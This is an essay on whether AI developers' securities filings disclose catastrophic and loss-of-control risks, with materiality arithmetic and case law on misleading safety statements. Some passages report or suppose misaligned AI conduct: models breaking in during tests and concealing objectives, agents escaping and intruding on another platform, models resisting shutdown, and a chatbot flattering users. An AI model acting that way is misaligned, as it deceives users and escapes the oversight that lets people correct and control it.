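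OpenAI's public reports on its own failures suggest what a candid prospectus could contain. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In its account, OpenAI admitted that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but that it released the update anyway because its other tests and a trial with users had gone well. An investor can learn from this how OpenAI acted when its testers' concerns conflicted with its measures of popularity, which is more useful than a general warning that models may behave unexpectedly. But OpenAI chose what to include in the account, and it faced no shareholder suit over what it left out.

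### Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta

Microsoft has been OpenAI's largest outside shareholder for most of OpenAI's history, and held about 27% after OpenAI changed its structure. The public can therefore learn about OpenAI's finances indirectly, from Microsoft's accounts. In the quarter that ended in September 2025, for example, the investment reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion. The public cannot work out OpenAI's safety risks from a shareholder's accounts in a similar way.

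Microsoft warned shareholders in its annual report for the 2018 financial year that algorithms might be flawed, that data might be biased and that some uses of AI raised ethical issues. Alphabet, which owns Google, added a shorter warning in its report for 2018, saying that products using AI could raise new ethical, technological and legal challenges. Both companies wrote these passages years before ChatGPT, when the main public worries about AI were biased decisions and facial recognition.

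Microsoft warned in 2018 that "inappropriate or controversial data practices" could impair the acceptance of AI, and SpaceX used the same phrase in its prospectus eight years later. Lawyers reuse text that has caused no trouble, so a risk factor may reflect an earlier company's filing more than the current company's own risks.

In May 2023, senior people at both companies signed a much graver public warning. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories included Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, Alphabet's main AI laboratory.

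In its next annual report, published two months later, Microsoft expanded the passage on AI to say that generated content might be offensive, illegal or harmful, and that poor practices by Microsoft or others could lead to incidents that hurt individuals, customers or society. The passage did not mention extinction. Alphabet warned in its report for 2023 that unintended consequences or uses of its AI tools could harm human rights, privacy and employment, leading to lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Meta's report for 2024 dealt mostly with the possibility that its huge spending on AI would not pay off. It also included a list of possible misuses, which SpaceX's list later resembled.

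The extinction statement was a personal declaration, so it is only a rough guide to what the companies believed. Their safety frameworks are a better comparison:

- Microsoft's framework of February 2025 covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy.
- Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. In September 2025 it added the possibility that a model might interfere with its operators' ability to direct it or shut it down.
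- Meta's framework of February 2025 covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It does not treat loss of control as a category.

Meta is therefore the most consistent of the three, since it left loss of control out of both documents, though the omission reflects poorly on its safety framework. In July 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence "will raise novel safety concerns" while announcing that Meta would try to build it.

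Alphabet's safety framework and annual reports differ more. The framework includes preparations for a model that resists being shut down, while the AI passages in the annual reports have dealt with harmful content and lawsuits. Most of this difference is innocent, because the framework describes what the company will do if a future model reaches certain abilities, and the annual report covers risks that management already considers material. Alphabet also earned about three-quarters of its $350 billion revenue in 2024 from advertising, so having to withdraw a failed model might have little effect on shareholders.

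The argument from size works for a failed product but not for a catastrophe. If a company caused a catastrophe, all its assets, including any advertising business, would be exposed to liability, so a large company has more to lose than a small one. Alphabet could still argue that a catastrophe is too unlikely to be a material risk.

Legal status also explains part of the gap between these companies and Anthropic. A company selling shares for the first time writes its risk factors from scratch, under strict liability and close review, while one that has filed for twenty years usually starts from last year's text and adds only what has changed. The reports quoted here also predate the break-ins of 2026, so they are better evidence of how slowly large companies revise their warnings than of what those companies would tell investors about loss of control today.

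### Two Chinese developers in Hong Kong

Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers of large models, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. A Hong Kong prospectus must also describe the risks of the investment, and buyers can sue over untrue statements in it. But Hong Kong has no class actions for shareholders, so companies there have less reason than American ones to write risk factors as a defence against lawsuits. The main threat comes from the market regulator, the Securities and Futures Commission, which in 2012 obtained a court order that made Hontex, a fabric maker with a misleading prospectus, offer to buy back about HK$1 billion of its shares.

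The two developers' best-known risks were specific disputes with the US government and American studios. The government had put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, restricting the company's access to American technology. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery had sued MiniMax in September 2025, claiming that its video tool copied their characters. Both disputes had an obvious financial cost, so they belonged in a prospectus under either country's standard of materiality.

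The companies also have different priorities because of Chinese law. Since August 2023, anyone who offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to keep its output within political limits set by the state. A chatbot that produces forbidden content could suddenly lose its market, which makes harmful content a more immediate business risk than loss of control.

Zhipu had nevertheless joined Western developers in a voluntary commitment to governments and the public at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. It promised to publish a safety framework and to define risks so severe that it would not release a model that posed them. Zhipu would only have to tell shareholders whether it had kept this commitment if the answer could affect their investment.

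### The companies against the four questions

The table covers the companies that file in the US. For Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, it describes the passages on AI in the annual reports discussed above.

| Company and document | Loss of control | Misuse | Past incidents as facts | Danger tied to its own models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, prospectus of October 2026 | Yes, mostly as a concern that people have raised | Yes, including weapons | Yes: break-ins during tests, concealed objectives | Yes |
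| SpaceX, amended prospectus of June 2026 | No; "AI deception" listed without explanation | Yes, especially sexual images | Partly: investigations, lawsuits, lost markets, unspecified misuse | Yes for harmful content, no for autonomy |
| OpenAI, draft of 2026 | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential |
| Microsoft, report for fiscal 2023 | No | Harmful content and poor practices | No | Yes, along with other companies' models |
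| Alphabet, report for 2023 | No | Unintended uses of its tools | No | Yes |
| Meta, report for 2024 | No | Yes, as something it cannot rule out | No | Yes |

Every company that has published its warnings mentions harmful output or misuse. Such harm has already cost companies money through lawsuits and lost advertising, so a lawyer can easily explain why it matters to shareholders. The companies describe different risks in detail, and much of that variation comes from differences in their businesses. SpaceX wrote more about sexual images because it sold a tool that people used to make them, and Anthropic wrote more about software agents because businesses pay it to run them.

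The first column is harder to explain this way. SpaceX and Anthropic both train frontier models, and both sold shares to the public in 2026 under Item 105. Anthropic depends on AI for all its revenue, so a disaster with its models would threaten the whole company sooner. But SpaceX was asking investors to pay for a future in which AI would be far larger than its other businesses, so it is hard to see why loss of control would be a material risk for Anthropic and not for SpaceX. The SEC let both offerings proceed, which suggests that in practice developers can decide whether to warn investors about it.

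## Whether a small chance of catastrophe matters to a shareholder

The four positions disagree first about whether a possible catastrophe matters financially to shareholders. Defenders of existing law think that a danger grave enough to alarm the public is usually grave enough to matter to an investor, so companies already have to disclose it. People who want disclosure to the public reply that shareholders can lose only what they invested, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on others. Both claims can be true, because an accident could matter to investors and still do most of its harm to other people.

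### Probability and magnitude

The legal test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic v Levinson* (1988), the case about secret merger talks. Basic's lawyers argued that such talks should not be material until the two companies had agreed on a price and a structure. The Court rejected that rule and adopted a test from an earlier case, under which a judge weighs the probability of an uncertain event against its expected size "in light of the totality of the company activity". Courts would presumably reject a rule that no danger from AI is material until an accident has happened, for the same reason.

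The Court also endorsed a remark by Henry Friendly, an appeals judge, about mergers in which a small company is bought out. Friendly called such a merger the most important event in the company's life, "to wit, its death". He therefore thought that news of it could become material earlier than news of lesser deals, even though most early merger talks probably fail. An accident that bankrupted an AI developer would also end the company, so by Friendly's reasoning even a low probability of such an accident could be material.

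The comparison with mergers has limits. Basic's merger talks were already under way, and the Court told judges to look for evidence such as board resolutions and instructions to bankers. A catastrophe doesn't produce such evidence in advance. The nearest equivalents might be a board's discussion of the danger, an internal estimate of its likelihood or a decision to hold back a model. The Court also measured magnitude by the event's effect on the company that issued the shares, not on outsiders.

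### A worked example

Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, and its models have a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that makes its shares worthless and does $20 trillion of harm, including the shareholders' loss. These figures are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

The shareholders' expected loss for the year is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. The expected total harm is 1% of $20 trillion, or $200 billion. Other people bear $190 billion, or 95%, of the expected harm. That share stays the same however likely the accident is, but the shareholders' expected loss changes in proportion to the probability.

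| Yearly chance of the accident | Shareholders' expected loss in one year | Expected total harm in one year | Fall in the shares' value if the danger recurs every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.1 billion | $2 billion | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | $20 billion | 3% |
| 1% | $10 billion | $200 billion | 21% |
| 10% | $100 billion | $2 trillion | 75% |

The last column matters most to someone buying shares, because a share is a claim on many years of profit and the company has to survive each of them. The column assumes that investors want an 8% annual return and expect payouts to grow by 4% a year for as long as the company lasts. Under those assumptions, the shares would be worth 25 times next year's payout if there were no risk of ruin, but slightly less than 20 times with a 1% chance of ruin every year.

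Accountants often use 5% as a rough threshold for materiality. In 1999 the SEC's staff accepted this as a starting point, but not as a substitute for judgment. The expected loss in a single year reaches 5% of the company's value only when the chance of the accident is 5%. But over the life of the company, a yearly chance of about one in 500 is enough to reduce the value of the shares by 5%. At 1% a year, the danger is clearly material. At one in 10,000, a company could reasonably leave the risk out of its disclosures, even though the expected harm to everyone would be $2 billion a year.

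Nobody can measure the probability well enough to choose a row in the table. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far more. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade comes to at least 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly, which would put it in the third row or below. But he was talking about AI from any developer, and mostly about systems that do not exist yet. A company's lawyers could argue for the first row without saying anything an outsider could disprove.

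### What limited liability leaves out

If the accident did $200 trillion of harm instead of $20 trillion, the shareholders' expected loss would still be $10 billion a year, because limited liability means they cannot lose more than their shares are worth. The proportion of the harm that falls on others would rise to 99.5%.

This affects what shareholders want the company to do, as well as what they want to know. The original accident would do $20 trillion of harm. A safeguard that cost $15 billion a year and removed the danger completely would prevent $200 billion of expected harm a year, but it would save the shareholders only $10 billion, so a company run purely for their financial benefit would not buy it. Telling the shareholders everything about the danger would not change the result, because even with a perfect understanding of the risk they would prefer to take it.

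That is the best argument for giving the public its own disclosure, such as Chakravorti's Public Risk Statement, because investors who have the information may not act on it as the public would wish. Investors still have reason to want the information, since $10 billion a year is a lot of money.

### When nobody is left to be paid

Extinction is a stranger case because investors would die as well as lose their investment. In a securities-law blog post, *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's 'Judgment Day'?*, Ervine (2026) noted that investment risk assumes people can still invest, and wondered who could sue afterwards. She also thought it would seem strange for a prospectus to promise that AI could transform the world for the better without mentioning that AI could end it.

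The risk that an AI developer's models will kill everyone need not lower its share price relative to other companies' share prices. Suppose that one share will pay $100 in ten years and another will pay $50, and that investors come to believe there is a 10% chance that nobody will be alive to collect. Both shares lose a tenth of their value, and the first still costs twice as much as the second. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) gives the general result that, if two assets pay out at the same time, the ratio of their prices depends only on what investors expect in the futures where a payout is still worth something. An investor who fears extinction therefore gains nothing by selling shares in an AI developer and buying shares in a supermarket chain.

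Interest rates could in theory reflect investors' fear of an AI catastrophe. People who doubt that they will be alive in 2050 have less reason to save for it, so borrowers would have to offer them higher interest. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, show that standard theory predicts higher rates if investors expect either extinction or AI that makes everyone much richer, so an observer could not tell from a rise alone which outcome they expected.

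Andrews and Farboodi found that US government bond yields fell around the time of 30 AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Some fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point, and the declines lasted about six weeks. In the simplest economic model, a fall that size means that the average release either lowered the growth investors expected or reduced the yearly chance they gave to an extreme outcome, good or bad, by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be odd if each new AI model had made investors less worried about extinction, and there are other explanations, such as AI shifting wealth to people who save more. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes an economic model in which rates fall almost to zero while growth jumps from 2% to 11%. Bond investors seem to react to progress in AI, but nobody can yet work out the odds of extinction from their reaction,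 and bond yields would not show which company was responsible anyway.

An investor's interest differs most from everyone's interest when there is a small chance of catastrophe. Someone who cared only about expected returns would accept a 10% chance of extinction in exchange for a gain of a little over 11% if humanity survived. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would accept a one-off risk of extinction only if it were below 0.28%. Most shareholders would surely refuse the 10% risk too, but they would do so because they want to live, which has little to do with the value of their shares.

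### Smaller accidents, bans and pauses

Defenders of existing law can base their case on risks smaller than extinction. A developer careless enough to cause a catastrophe will probably get into lesser trouble first, and that will cost it money. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, said in Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) that he was far less worried about the end of humanity than about operational or security failures "with real financial consequences". He gave the security company CrowdStrike as an example.

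In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest US companies $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike's market value fell by more than that on the first day, although its shares later recovered. In an accident of this size, shareholders can temporarily lose as much as the victims do, which is the reverse of the worked example.

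Even one death can matter financially. After one of its self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber stopped testing on public roads for about nine months, and it told investors about the death in its 2019 prospectus. A Singapore wealth manager recalled this precedent when Lim asked about Anthropic's filing.

Governments can also impose losses on shareholders before any catastrophe happens. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Axios that some people fear talk of doom could lead the White House to take a stake in an AI company, diluting everyone else's shares. A ban could cost shareholders more. If the developer in the worked example faces a 10% yearly chance of a ban that cuts its value by a fifth, shareholders' expected loss from the ban is $20 billion a year, twice their expected loss from the catastrophe. They therefore have good reason to ask about the developer's safeguards even if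 they ignore the catastrophe.

This reply restores much of the case for existing law, but it assumes that the smaller risks rise and fall with the large one, which may not be true. A company can reduce the chance of a ban by lobbying, or by keeping its incidents quiet, without making its models any safer. A model that conceals its objectives might also cause no minor incidents before it causes a major one. And a company that thinks of danger as regulatory risk may describe it that way to investors, as SpaceX did when it warned that public fears about AI could lead to government restrictions.

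### Investors who own a little of everything

Many of the largest shareholders are pension funds and index funds that own a small part of almost every listed company. When one company harms others, these funds bear some of the loss through their other holdings. Investors who press oil companies to cut emissions have used this reasoning for years.

Suppose a fund owns 5% of every listed company, including the developer in the example, and that $6 trillion of the $19 trillion of outside harm falls on other listed companies. In the accident, the fund would lose $50 billion on the developer and $300 billion on its other shares. Its expected loss is $3.5 billion a year, and its share of the $15 billion safeguard would be $750 million, so it would want the developer to buy the safeguard, although an investor who owned only the developer's shares would refuse. If the "reasonable investor" in securities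 law is an investor like this fund, much of the harm to outsiders becomes a financial matter, and the SEC could defend a safety rule as protection for investors.

The argument is attractive partly because it doesn't require anyone to change their values. But $13 trillion of the harm in the example still falls outside the stock market, on people's health, homes, governments and unlisted businesses. The fund would also share in the gains if AI raised profits at its other companies, so it might prefer faster development to safer development. Fund managers also have a reason to stay passive, because a manager who pays to investigate a developer's safety shares the benefit with every rival fund.

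The law is another obstacle for diversified shareholders. In McRitchie v. Zuckerberg (2024), a Meta shareholder with a diversified portfolio argued that the company's directors should consider the damage Meta did to his other investments. Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed the case because directors of an ordinary corporation owe their duties to shareholders as owners of that corporation. Anthropic's directors have more freedom because it is a public benefit corporation, but they have no duty to protect an index fund's other holdings either. The U.S. Supreme Court also told judges to weigh an event against the company's own activity, which leaves little room to count losses elsewhere in a portfolio. In addition, founders whose wealth is concentrated in their companies hold much of the voting power at Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX.

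### What investors did in 2026

Investors have mostly not treated catastrophe as their concern. In September, Axios asked S&P analyst Naveen Sarma whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse, and he answered "No." Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said the focus was on revenue. Some investors even saw the danger as good for business, because governments and companies would have to buy AI to defend themselves against it.

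After weeks of falls, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq both closed higher on 26 October, the day Anthropic filed its prospectus, and Lim credits the filing with giving shares a boost. This is poor evidence of how investors reacted to the warning about existential risk. Anthropic's shares were not yet trading, the filing also reported the company's rapid growth, and Reuters had reported the wording of the warning four weeks earlier.

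On 18 November Anthropic priced its shares at $83, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion. The expected range had been $70 to $78. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) quotes two sceptics, neither of whom raised safety. Will Hobbs of the investment manager Brooks Macdonald found the valuation "too rich for our tastes" and mentioned unknowns such as the size of the market and how well Anthropic could hold off competitors. The billionaire investor Ken Fisher said that better moments to buy often come long after an offering.

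On the first day of trading, Amodei named loss of control as one of AI's risks and said Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026). The share price then moved a long way in both directions.

| Date in November 2026 | Price of one share |
|---|---|
| 18th, offering price | $83 |
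| 19th, first trade | $111.50 |
| 19th, close | Just over $97 |
| 20th, during the day | About $86 |
| Week of the 23rd, lowest point | $73.85 |
| 30th, close | $106.45 |

US share indexes hit seven-month lows on the day Anthropic's shares debuted (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). By the next day, the shares had lost most of their first-day gain (Nolan, *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading*, 2026). They fell below the offering price on 24 November (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels*, 2026) and recovered within a week (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026).

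Between the low and the close on the 30th, the company's value rose by 44%, or nearly $600 billion. Nobody learned anything in those few days that reduced the chance of a catastrophe enough to explain the rise. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) lists more ordinary influences on the debut, including worries about data centre debt and the resignation of the chief executive of Nvidia, the chip maker. If concern about safety had moved the price by 5%, nobody could have separated that effect from the others.

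### Insurers and shareholder votes

Insurers, which would have to pay for an accident, have been more nervous. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. In late 2025 several large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims involving AI, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions.

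Insurers can usually cope with one very large claim, but thousands of simultaneous claims from a flaw in the same model are much harder to cover. Anthropic warns of an extreme version of this problem, in which a catastrophe exceeds the capacity of the whole insurance industry. But an insurer may exclude a risk because it cannot estimate the probability, even if it suspects the risk is unlikely. Many of the claims that worry insurers are also more mundane, such as those over bad advice from a chatbot or copyright.

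Shareholder votes are even harder to interpret. After the 37.5% vote at Apple in 2024, Apple's shareholders rejected a proposal in February 2025 about how the company acquires data for AI, and that May Berkshire Hathaway's shareholders rejected a proposal for a board committee on AI. Such proposals have mostly concerned data, misinformation and oversight, so a vote against one is weak evidence of how shareholders view the risk of catastrophe. At Meta and Alphabet, the founders control most of the votes, so a proposal can fail even if most other shareholders support it.

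Companies also faced fewer obstacles to keeping shareholder proposals off the ballot in 2026. In November 2025 the SEC's staff said that for the coming season it would stop reviewing most companies' reasons for leaving proposals out. Anthropic has not yet held an annual meeting as a listed company, so its new shareholders have had no chance to vote on its safety.

### Why the share price cannot settle it

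Investors may pay a high price for a company's shares even if they fear a catastrophe. Suppose two investors both want a return of 8% a year. The first sees no danger and expects Anthropic's payouts to grow by 4% a year, so she would pay 25 times next year's payout. The second thinks there is a 1% chance every year that the company will be wiped out, but he expects growth of 5%, so he would pay about 24 times. An outsider could not tell from the price alone which of them had bought the shares.

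Fear of AI might even raise the price of AI shares. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) presents a model in which people buy AI shares as insurance, because the shares would do well if AI took their jobs. In the model, if the yearly chance of such an upheaval is 1%, AI shares cost about twice as much as other shares relative to their dividends. The ratio falls to 1.7 if one in five upheavals kills everyone, because the insurance is then less likely to pay anyone. AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline, and he says that one proposition, on a different question, is incorrect as written.

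The price also doesn't show that investors weighed the danger and found it small. Under Basic, a court may presume that the price reflects Anthropic's public warnings. But investors can know about a risk without having any way to value it, and Sarma said that the end of civilisation didn't generally come up in meetings. Investors who cannot hedge against that risk may be quite rational to ignore it.

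The share price's reaction to a sudden disclosure would be better evidence of whether investors care about a risk than the level of the price. If a developer revealed that it had hidden a failed safety test, and its shares fell 8% within an hour while the rest of the market was steady, it would be hard to argue that investors did not care about that test.

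## Which misleading safety statements the law can punish

If a developer hid a failed safety test and its shares fell when the news came out, investors' chances of winning a lawsuit would depend mostly on what the company had said about its tests while it was hiding the failure. Defenders of existing law count on the antifraud rules to keep developers honest about danger. Supporters of a dedicated safety rule can reply that, in AI cases, the SEC has used those rules against companies that exaggerated what their technology could do.

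### Enforcement so far

The SEC brought its first AI washing cases in March 2024, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions (SEC, 2024). It then charged Presto Automation, which sold drive-through ordering software and whose shares traded on Nasdaq until 2024 (SEC, 2025). In April 2025 it sued the founder of Nate, a private company with a shopping app, for misleading investors who had paid over $42 million for its shares (SEC, *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger*, 2025).

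| Company | Claim | What the SEC found or alleged | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | Its AI used clients' data to predict which companies were "about to make it big" | It did not have this technology | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 |
| Presto Automation | Its own AI made human order-takers unnecessary | People helped with the vast majority of orders, and an earlier version ran on another company's AI | None, because the company cooperated and made changes |
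| Nate | Its AI completed purchases without human involvement | Contract workers typed in the orders | Undecided as of June 2026; the SEC wants fines, repayment and a ban on running listed companies |

The first three companies settled without admitting or denying the findings. Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, has pleaded not guilty to parallel criminal charges. In *The First Real Test* (2026), the law firm Quinn Emanuel expects his case to be the first in which a court hears both sides of an AI washing claim.

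The firm's survey also covers Kubient, an advertising company that told investors in its IPO prospectus that its AI prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products. According to the SEC, the company had analysed no actual data. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty to criminal charges and received a prison sentence of a year and a day.

None of the companies in Quinn Emanuel's survey got into trouble for understating a danger. But Kubient made up a test result, and the law would probably treat a made-up safety score just as severely. The same law would apply to a developer that falsely claimed its model had a dangerous ability in order to impress investors, since that would be ordinary AI washing.

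Shareholders are suing over AI more often. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) counted 15 AI-related class actions in the first half of 2026, nearly as many as the 16 in all of 2025. The 15 suits made up 13% of securities class actions of the main types, but 73% of the fall in market value associated with all the suits. Cornerstone sorts the AI suits by type of business, such as AI development or data centres, so its totals do not show how many were about safety.

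In the clearest case of 2026 about safety statements, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX in November over sexual deepfakes made with Grok and accused it of falsely marketing Grok and X as generally safe (The News International, 2026, *Two States sue SpaceX over Grok-generated deepfakes and alleged safety failures*). The states relied on consumer-protection law, which doesn't require anyone to have lost money on shares.

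Other recent suits are mainly about what companies did. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for "failing to keep its models secure", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Four nonprofits are seeking a court order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), begins with an account of AI agents escaping from OpenAI and breaking into another company's platform. A shareholder suit against Alphabet's board accuses the company of misleading the public, but it concerns copyright and biometric data used in training, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*.

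Securities law covers statements about safety, although there have been no securities cases about AI safety. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in 2018, the company said in a press release that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The SEC accused Boeing of knowing about a continuing safety problem, and in 2022 the company paid $200 million to settle. After a dam owned by the Brazilian mining company Vale collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people, the SEC sued Vale over assurances it had given about its dams, including in its sustainability reports. Vale settled for $55.9 million. Companies write sustainability reports, like system cards, mainly for readers other than investors.

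In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by shareholders who said Tesla had overstated how well and how safely its self-driving software worked. Investors usually lose such cases because of one of five legal doctrines, all of which would apply to AI developers.

### Silence and half-truths

In Macquarie v. Moab Partners, investors sued a company that stored heavy fuel oil. The company had not discussed with investors an international shipping rule that was about to reduce demand for the oil. Its shares fell by about 41% when it reported losing storage business. The Supreme Court held that pure silence cannot support a private suit under the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements, but a half-truth can. In the Court's example, a child who has eaten a whole cake is silent if he tells his parents nothing about it, but tells a half-truth if he says he had dessert.

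Suppose a developer's new model fails two of its twelve safety tests. If the next quarterly report doesn't mention testing, investors have no claim under that part of the rule. But if the report says "The model completed all twelve of our safety tests before release", investors could sue, because most readers would assume that the model had passed them all.

Courts define half-truths narrowly. The clothing retailer Gap blamed weak sales partly on supply-chain delays, without mentioning that it had overestimated demand for a new range of plus-size clothes. In *Smith v. The Gap, Inc.* (2026), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, held that discussing one aspect of sales did not oblige the company to discuss the others. By the same reasoning, a developer that publishes its test results on cyberattacks could probably leave out its results on biological weapons, as long as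 it did not imply that the published results were complete.

Silence is riskier in a prospectus, because Section 11 also covers leaving out facts that the SEC's rules require. The SEC can enforce its disclosure rules against a company even when private investors cannot sue.

### Risks that have already happened

A company's warning that criminals could get past its biological safeguards is misleading if the company knows they already have. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has allowed investors to sue over this kind of warning.

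In the first case, Alphabet discovered in 2018 that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. In its next two quarterly reports, the company told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit revived the investors' suit in 2021, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle it.

In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that other companies might misuse its users' data. It already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had done so. The trial judge dismissed a claim that the warning was misleading because the misconduct was public, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court thought this "overlooks the reality of what Facebook knew", according to The D&O Diary's *Ninth Circuit Revives in Part Facebook Privacy Related Suit* (2023). The appeals ruling, *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc*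 (2023), allowed the claim to proceed even though Facebook did not yet know how much harm would follow.

Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the securities industry group SIFMA supported the company in their *Brief for the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2024). The U.S. Department of Justice supported the investors, arguing that a risk factor can falsely imply that a risk has not yet materialised. The Court heard the case but dismissed it without deciding it. In February 2026, nearly a decade after the annual report, the trial judge's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) allowed part of the case to continue.

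Appeals courts still disagree about whether a warning in the future tense, by itself, tells investors anything about the present. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio and two other states, thinks it does not, according to the law firm Alston & Bird in *Risk Factors Are Forward-Looking by Design* (2026).

### Vague praise

Lawyers call a statement like "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" puffery, meaning praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. When Gap's chief executive told investors that demand for the plus-size range was "strong", the Second Circuit called this puffery and added that it was consistent with the customer figures she had given. Anthropic also called the safeguards on Fable 5.2 "strong", and an investor who sued over that word alone would probably lose.

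A court could check a specific claim such as "Our filter blocked 99% of dangerous requests in testing." If the true figure was 80%, the company would have made a false statement of fact. A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by replacing the number with an adjective, which makes the product harder to judge. But praise can still be fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false. Boeing's sentence about its plane was also fairly vague, but because of the settlement, no judge decided whether it was puffery.

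### Opinions about danger

Most overall judgments about AI risk are opinions. The leading case on opinions is Omnicare v. Laborers District Council (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal. The federal government later sued it for taking kickbacks.

The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. But a company can be liable if it did not hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about the basis for the opinion that conflict with what a reader would assume. For example, someone who reads that a company believes its conduct is lawful may well assume that it has asked a lawyer.

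Suppose a developer writes "We believe our model poses a very low risk of sabotaging customers' systems." Readers would assume that the developer had tested for sabotage. The sentence would be misleading if it had run no tests, or if its safety team had rated the risk as high and executives had overruled the team. One researcher's doubts would not be enough to make the sentence misleading. The Court said that investors would not expect to hear about a single junior lawyer's doubts when six senior colleagues had approved. It is much less clear what a company should disclose when its experts are evenly split, as they often are about AI.

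Anthropic's February rating of its biological risk overlooked the contractor platforms, so it is a real example of an opinion with an incomplete basis. An investor could argue that the rating implied Anthropic had checked every platform. But Anthropic was private at the time, and if nobody there had noticed the lapse, a suit under Rule 10b-5 would fail for lack of intent.

### Forecasts

"We expect our safeguards to keep pace with our models" is a forecast. The 1995 statute protects a listed company from liability for a forecast if meaningful warnings accompanied it, or if investors cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false.

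The statute does not apply to Anthropic's prospectus. If Anthropic had put that sentence there, it would have had to rely on the judge-made "bespeaks caution" doctrine, which lacks the second defence. Anthropic could use the statute for its first earnings call as a listed company.

The statute protects only the part of a sentence that is about the future. A developer that said "Our safeguards stop every known attack and will stop new ones" would still be answerable for the claim about known attacks. The statute also offers no protection against enforcement actions by the SEC.

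### A model that "could" escape

Suppose a developer's model breaks out of a test environment in March and spends six hours on the open internet. The head of safety reads the engineers' report on the escape. In June the company goes public, warning in its prospectus that "our models could escape a test environment." A newspaper reveals the March escape in September, and the shares fall 15%.

In California, where most of the leading developers are based, investors would have a good case that "could" was misleading, but they would need to show that the company knew about the escape. Alston & Bird describes a July 2026 Ninth Circuit decision about SunPower, a solar company that warned of possible component failures when some of its connectors were already cracking. The investors lost because they could not plausibly allege that anyone at SunPower knew about the cracks when it issued the warning.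 The court held that a risk has not "materialised" until the company knows about the defect.

If our developer had discovered the March escape only in July, it would probably have a defence to a fraud claim. Such a late discovery is realistic, since Anthropic found its own models' break-ins by going back over old test runs. Awkwardly, the SunPower rule can make a company that monitors its models badly safer in court than one that monitors them well.

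In New York, the result would depend more on context. In a case against Gap, the Second Circuit refused to treat every warning about a risk that has already happened as misleading. Gap had warned that it might misjudge fashion and have to sell clothes at a discount. All clothing retailers do this regularly, and Gap had admitted making such mistakes before. The court said an earlier case against Peloton was different because Peloton had described excess stock as only a possibility when over 91% of its inventory was unsold.

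An escape is a specific event, so it looks more like Peloton's problem than Gap's. But if escapes became so common that every investor expected them, a developer could argue that nobody would take a warning that one "could" happen to mean that none had.

The company might also argue that the escape was harmless and therefore immaterial. The law firm Bracewell concluded in *Triggers and Risks* (2025) that a company must sometimes mention a past event that poses no known continuing risk, depending on the circumstances and the wording. A 15% fall in the share price would help the investors argue that the escape was material.

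They could sue under Section 11, Rule 10b-5 or both.

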